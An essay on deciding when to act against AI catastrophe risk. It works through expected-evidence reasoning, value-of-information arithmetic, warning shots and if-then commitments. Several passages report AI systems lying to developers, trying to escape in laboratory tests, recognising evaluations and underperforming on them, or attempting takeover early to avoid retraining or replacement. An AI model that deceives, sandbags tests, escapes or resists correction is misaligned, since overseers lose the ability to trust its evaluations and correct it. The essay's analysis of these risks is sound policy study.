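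A survey could collect the necessary data by asking people, before an event, for the three figures they would use to check their own consistency. After the event, it could ask them for their credence again and for a list of what surprised them. People who remember their forecast may stick to it just to be consistent, so the researchers should remind only half of them of it and compare the two halves.

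The 2023 collaboration already collected those three figures from 22 people, and almost all its questions resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answers to narrow the gap between the groups only slightly. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, the most useful question would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

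## Does believing now mean acting now?

Conservation of expected evidence constrains credences but doesn't weigh the costs of precautions, so a person who uses it to correct their credence in catastrophe from 3% to 9% still has to decide what to do. They may reasonably put off an expensive precaution until they know more, because what they learn might show that a different action is better. They aren't putting off the belief, since they have already corrected their credence.

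### What evidence is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never has negative expected value. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone betting on a racehorse should use everything they know about the race, since a probability based only on the jockey is also correct relative to that one fact.

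Suppose a person must choose an action and could first make a free observation with possible results E₁ to Eₙ. Let V(A|E₁) be the expected value of action A given the first result, and so on. If she chooses without looking, the best she can expect is

max over A of [P(E₁) × V(A|E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × V(A|Eₙ)]

If she looks first, she can expect

P(E₁) × [max over A of V(A|E₁)] + … + P(Eₙ) × [max over A of V(A|Eₙ)]

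Conservation of expected evidence lets her calculate the first line by averaging over results she never sees. She has to pick one action for all the results in that line, while in the second she can pick a different one for each. The second total is therefore at least as large as the first, and it is larger only if some possible result would change her choice.

Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. In one of her examples, a photographer is deciding whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take his pictures only in fine weather. By Good's theorem, a weather forecast is worth something to him if, and only if, a bad one would keep him at home.

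### A precaution that costs 10

Suppose, using invented units and figures, that an observer has a 5% credence in a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100, and can buy a precaution for 10 that is certain to prevent it. If she never buys it, she loses 5 on average, so it isn't worth buying yet. It becomes worth buying once her credence passes 10%.

Suppose there is a 9% chance of a warning that would raise her credence to 50%. If no warning comes, her credence falls to about 0.5%. She could wait and buy the precaution only after a warning.

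| Plan | Average cost of precaution | Average cost of catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Never act | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, and act only after a warning | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Her credence is correct from the start, but waiting is still by far the best plan. The remaining 0.5 comes from catastrophes that arrive without warning.

The result is different for the observer described earlier, who thinks an incident 90% likely and would assign a probability of 5.4% after it and 1% without it. Neither figure reaches 10%, so she would decline the precaution either way, and waiting for the incident gains her nothing. If the incident frightened her into buying the precaution, her average cost would rise from 5 to 9.1. Good's theorem assumes that people conditionalize on what they learn, and evidence can harm someone who predictably overreacts to it.

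A third observer puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% and the chance of an incident at 90%, and she expects an incident before 98% of catastrophes. She plans to buy the precaution when the incident comes, but that would raise her credence in catastrophe only to about 13%, and 12% is already enough to justify buying. Waiting helps her only if the incident does not come, which would lower her credence to 2.4% and save her the expense. Because of that possibility, waiting costs 9.2 on average, against 10 for acting now. The advantage disappears if the precaution has more than about a 6.5% chance of no longer working after the incident. So people who expect a warning, and already know they would act on it, usually have little reason to wait.

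### When the precaution may stop working

In environmental economics, Arrow and Fisher (1974) made a related argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness when it can't be restored afterwards and nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Preserving it for now has an extra value because the owner can still develop it later. The OECD defines this quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and there is something to learn in the meantime.

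With AI, the argument can favour either side, depending on which commitment is harder to undo. A large new regulatory system might be hard to dismantle, which is a reason to delay it. But humanity could never undo losing control of a powerful AI system, while a government that paused AI training could let it resume a year later.

So far, the example has assumed that the precaution still works after the warning. In the next table it may not, perhaps because the catastrophe follows too quickly. As before, the first observer's warning has a 9% chance of occurring and would raise her credence to 50%. The last column makes the catastrophe ten times as bad, because the loss of 100 was an arbitrary choice and many people would put the loss from human extinction far higher.

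| | Average cost if the loss is 100 | Average cost if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 |
| Never act | 5 | 50 |
| Wait; precaution 100% likely to work | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Wait; precaution 90% likely to work | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| Wait; precaution 50% likely to work | 3.7 | 28.4 |
| Wait; precaution 20% likely to work | 5.0 | 41.9 |

With the smaller loss, waiting is never worse than acting now, however unreliable the precaution becomes, because doing nothing would cost only 5. With the larger loss, waiting is better only if the precaution is at least 91% likely to work after the warning. Both columns use the same credences, so people who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about whether to wait.

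### Acting on thin evidence

Policymakers face this choice without knowing any of the figures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so governments risk entrenching measures that don't work if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The report deliberately recommends no policy.

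Early measures can fail. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers a question, and such rules may not cover this. In the example with the larger loss, suppose a precaution chosen today has only a 60% chance of being the right kind. Acting now then costs 30 on average, because the observer pays 10 and still has a 2% chance of losing 1,000. If a warning would show which precaution is right, waiting is better as long as that precaution is at least 46% likely to work in time.

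Their report also describes the other side of the dilemma. Leading AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A law started on the day of the warning may well come too late.

The calculation doesn't support waiting for conclusive evidence, though. If the observer has no more to learn, she should act at any credence above 10% with the smaller loss, or above 1% with the larger one. Someone who waits to be 95% sure would not act on the warning that raises their credence to 50%, and would then lose as much as someone who never intended to act.

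### The case against waiting for warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to halt frontier AI development now. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a clear warning may never come. They mainly worry about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They expect that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any earlier disaster would come from a much weaker system.

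In the example, this reduces the share of catastrophes that come after a warning, which was 90%. Suppose the loss is 1,000, the precaution always works in time, and a warning would still raise the observer's credence to 50%. If only half of catastrophes come after a warning, the average loss from waiting is 25.5, and acting now is much better. Waiting is better only if the share is above about 82%. Preparing for the warning does nothing about catastrophes that come without one.

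The weak point is the assumption that a dangerous AI would wait until it was sure to succeed. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a dangerous AI might misjudge its chances. It might also try early because it expected its developers to retrain or replace it. Nobody knows how common such failed attempts would be, and a person's estimate of this probably matters more to the case for waiting than how likely they think catastrophe is overall.

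Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would draw the wrong lesson from a warning. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. They think the response to COVID failed in this way. Biosecurity experts had long worried about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic might have begun with a leak, and that possibility alone seems reason enough to ban the riskiest research. But in August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted around the world.

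We can't tell from one pandemic, especially one whose origin experts still dispute, how governments would respond to an AI disaster. *Will there be warning shots?* also describes disasters that people learned a great deal from. Three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, and NASA's engineers identified the probable causes and changed the spacecraft. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Aviation investigators learn from crashes in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares think this worked because the engineers understood their machines, whereas AI developers mostly respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until it happens less often. If they are right, people might learn from a warning that something is wrong without learning what to do about it, which would remove one of the best reasons to wait.

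They describe the reaction to earlier signs, such as AI systems lying to their developers or trying to escape in laboratory tests, as "a collective shrug". They wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face, which led many people to express alarm publicly. But they also expected warnings to be ambiguous, and people could still dispute what that attack implies about superintelligence.

Their conclusion depends heavily on their very high estimate of the danger. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%, even an infallible answer tomorrow would save an average of only 0.5 of the precaution's cost of 10, because there is a 5% chance that the answer would make the precaution unnecessary. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can share most of their doubts about warnings and still think a halt costs too much.

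### Preparing a response

Instead of acting now or waiting passively, people can prepare a precaution so that it is more likely to work when they need it. Suppose the loss is 100, and the precaution has a 40% chance of working if people start planning it after the warning but a 90% chance if they plan it beforehand. Preparing is worth up to 2.25 to the first observer, almost a quarter of the price of the precaution, even though she thinks there is a 91% chance that she will never use it. Preparing is worth nothing to the second observer, who would do nothing even after the incident she expects.

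Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the power of preparation with the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, and they used the attacks as an opportunity to do it. The example supports the claim that governments use plans that already exist, but it also shows that such a plan can have little to do with the disaster that triggers it. People who have spent years preparing for a warning may exaggerate weak evidence when they get the chance, which would make the public less likely to believe the next warning.

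### Deciding in advance what would count

An if-then commitment specifies both the evidence and the response beforehand. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready. In its main example, a model could guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could then release the model only in ways that prevented even determined users from getting such help, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both should not release or even keep the model. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

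The commitment is attractive because people can sign it while disagreeing about whether the danger is near. If the protections cost 10, the expected cost is 6 for someone who thinks there is a 60% chance they will be needed, and 0.1 for someone who thinks the chance is 1%. The sceptic expects to give up almost nothing, and the worried person gets protection in the cases they worry about.

But they also have to agree on what to do if the capability appears. In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic expected to put the risk at 1% after such a finding, and the median concerned participant at 25%. If the loss would be 100, a precaution costing 10 is worth buying at 25% but far too expensive at 1%. Commitments are easier to agree on when the protections are cheap, and easier for weapons, where both sides can see how the harm would happen, than for loss of control.

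The commitment needs a test that shows when a model has the capability. The ideal test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could make a weapon, but that is unsafe. Evaluators therefore use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with harmless materials or questions about biology. Because these are easier than making a weapon, a model that fails them probably lacks the capability, but one that passes may still lack it. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends a buffer that makes the protections compulsory when tests suggest a model is close to having the capability.

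A buffer leaves more time to act but causes more false alarms. Suppose that 40% of the time, the first observer's warning comes too late for the precaution to work, so the average loss from waiting for it is 3.2. An earlier trigger would come before the same catastrophes and always leave enough time, but it would go off with a probability of 20% instead of 9%, and more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. It would still be the better choice, because its average loss is 2.5.

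A passed safety test is less reassuring if the model may have recognised it as a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often, and that they can also underperform on evaluations. Developers have sometimes acted without a clear result. In 2025 several added safeguards as a precaution, announcing that new models had set off early warnings or that they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain how well company frameworks for such decisions work, because few outsiders have checked compliance and no standard audits exist. Most of the frameworks are voluntary, so a company can rewrite the conditions that would require it to act if they become inconvenient.

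*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online post, proposes that companies honour the commitments people would have written a few years ago, as a remedy for moving the trigger after the fact. The post argues that a sensible list in 2020 would have included pausing if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals, and that systems have now done something at least close to that. It calls for a pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed.

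The post is right that a system only has to look potentially dangerous to justify a precaution. Its argument is weaker as a rule about evidence. Someone in 2020 might have imagined such deception in ordinary use of a much more capable system, so learning that a weaker system does it in a contrived experiment could reasonably produce a smaller update. But anyone can invent a distinction like this afterwards. A person who relies on it should be able to show that they would have drawn it in 2020, and should write down now which further behaviour would leave them no reason for a smaller update.

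### When a warning changes other people

Most precautions against an AI catastrophe need many people to agree. Suppose the third observer, at 12%, wants a law with a 5% chance of passing this year but a 40% chance of passing after a serious incident. The incident would raise her own credence in catastrophe by only about one percentage point, but it would make the law eight times as likely to pass. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't constrain how willing other people will be to act, so it makes sense for her to draft the law now and save much of her campaigning for after the incident.
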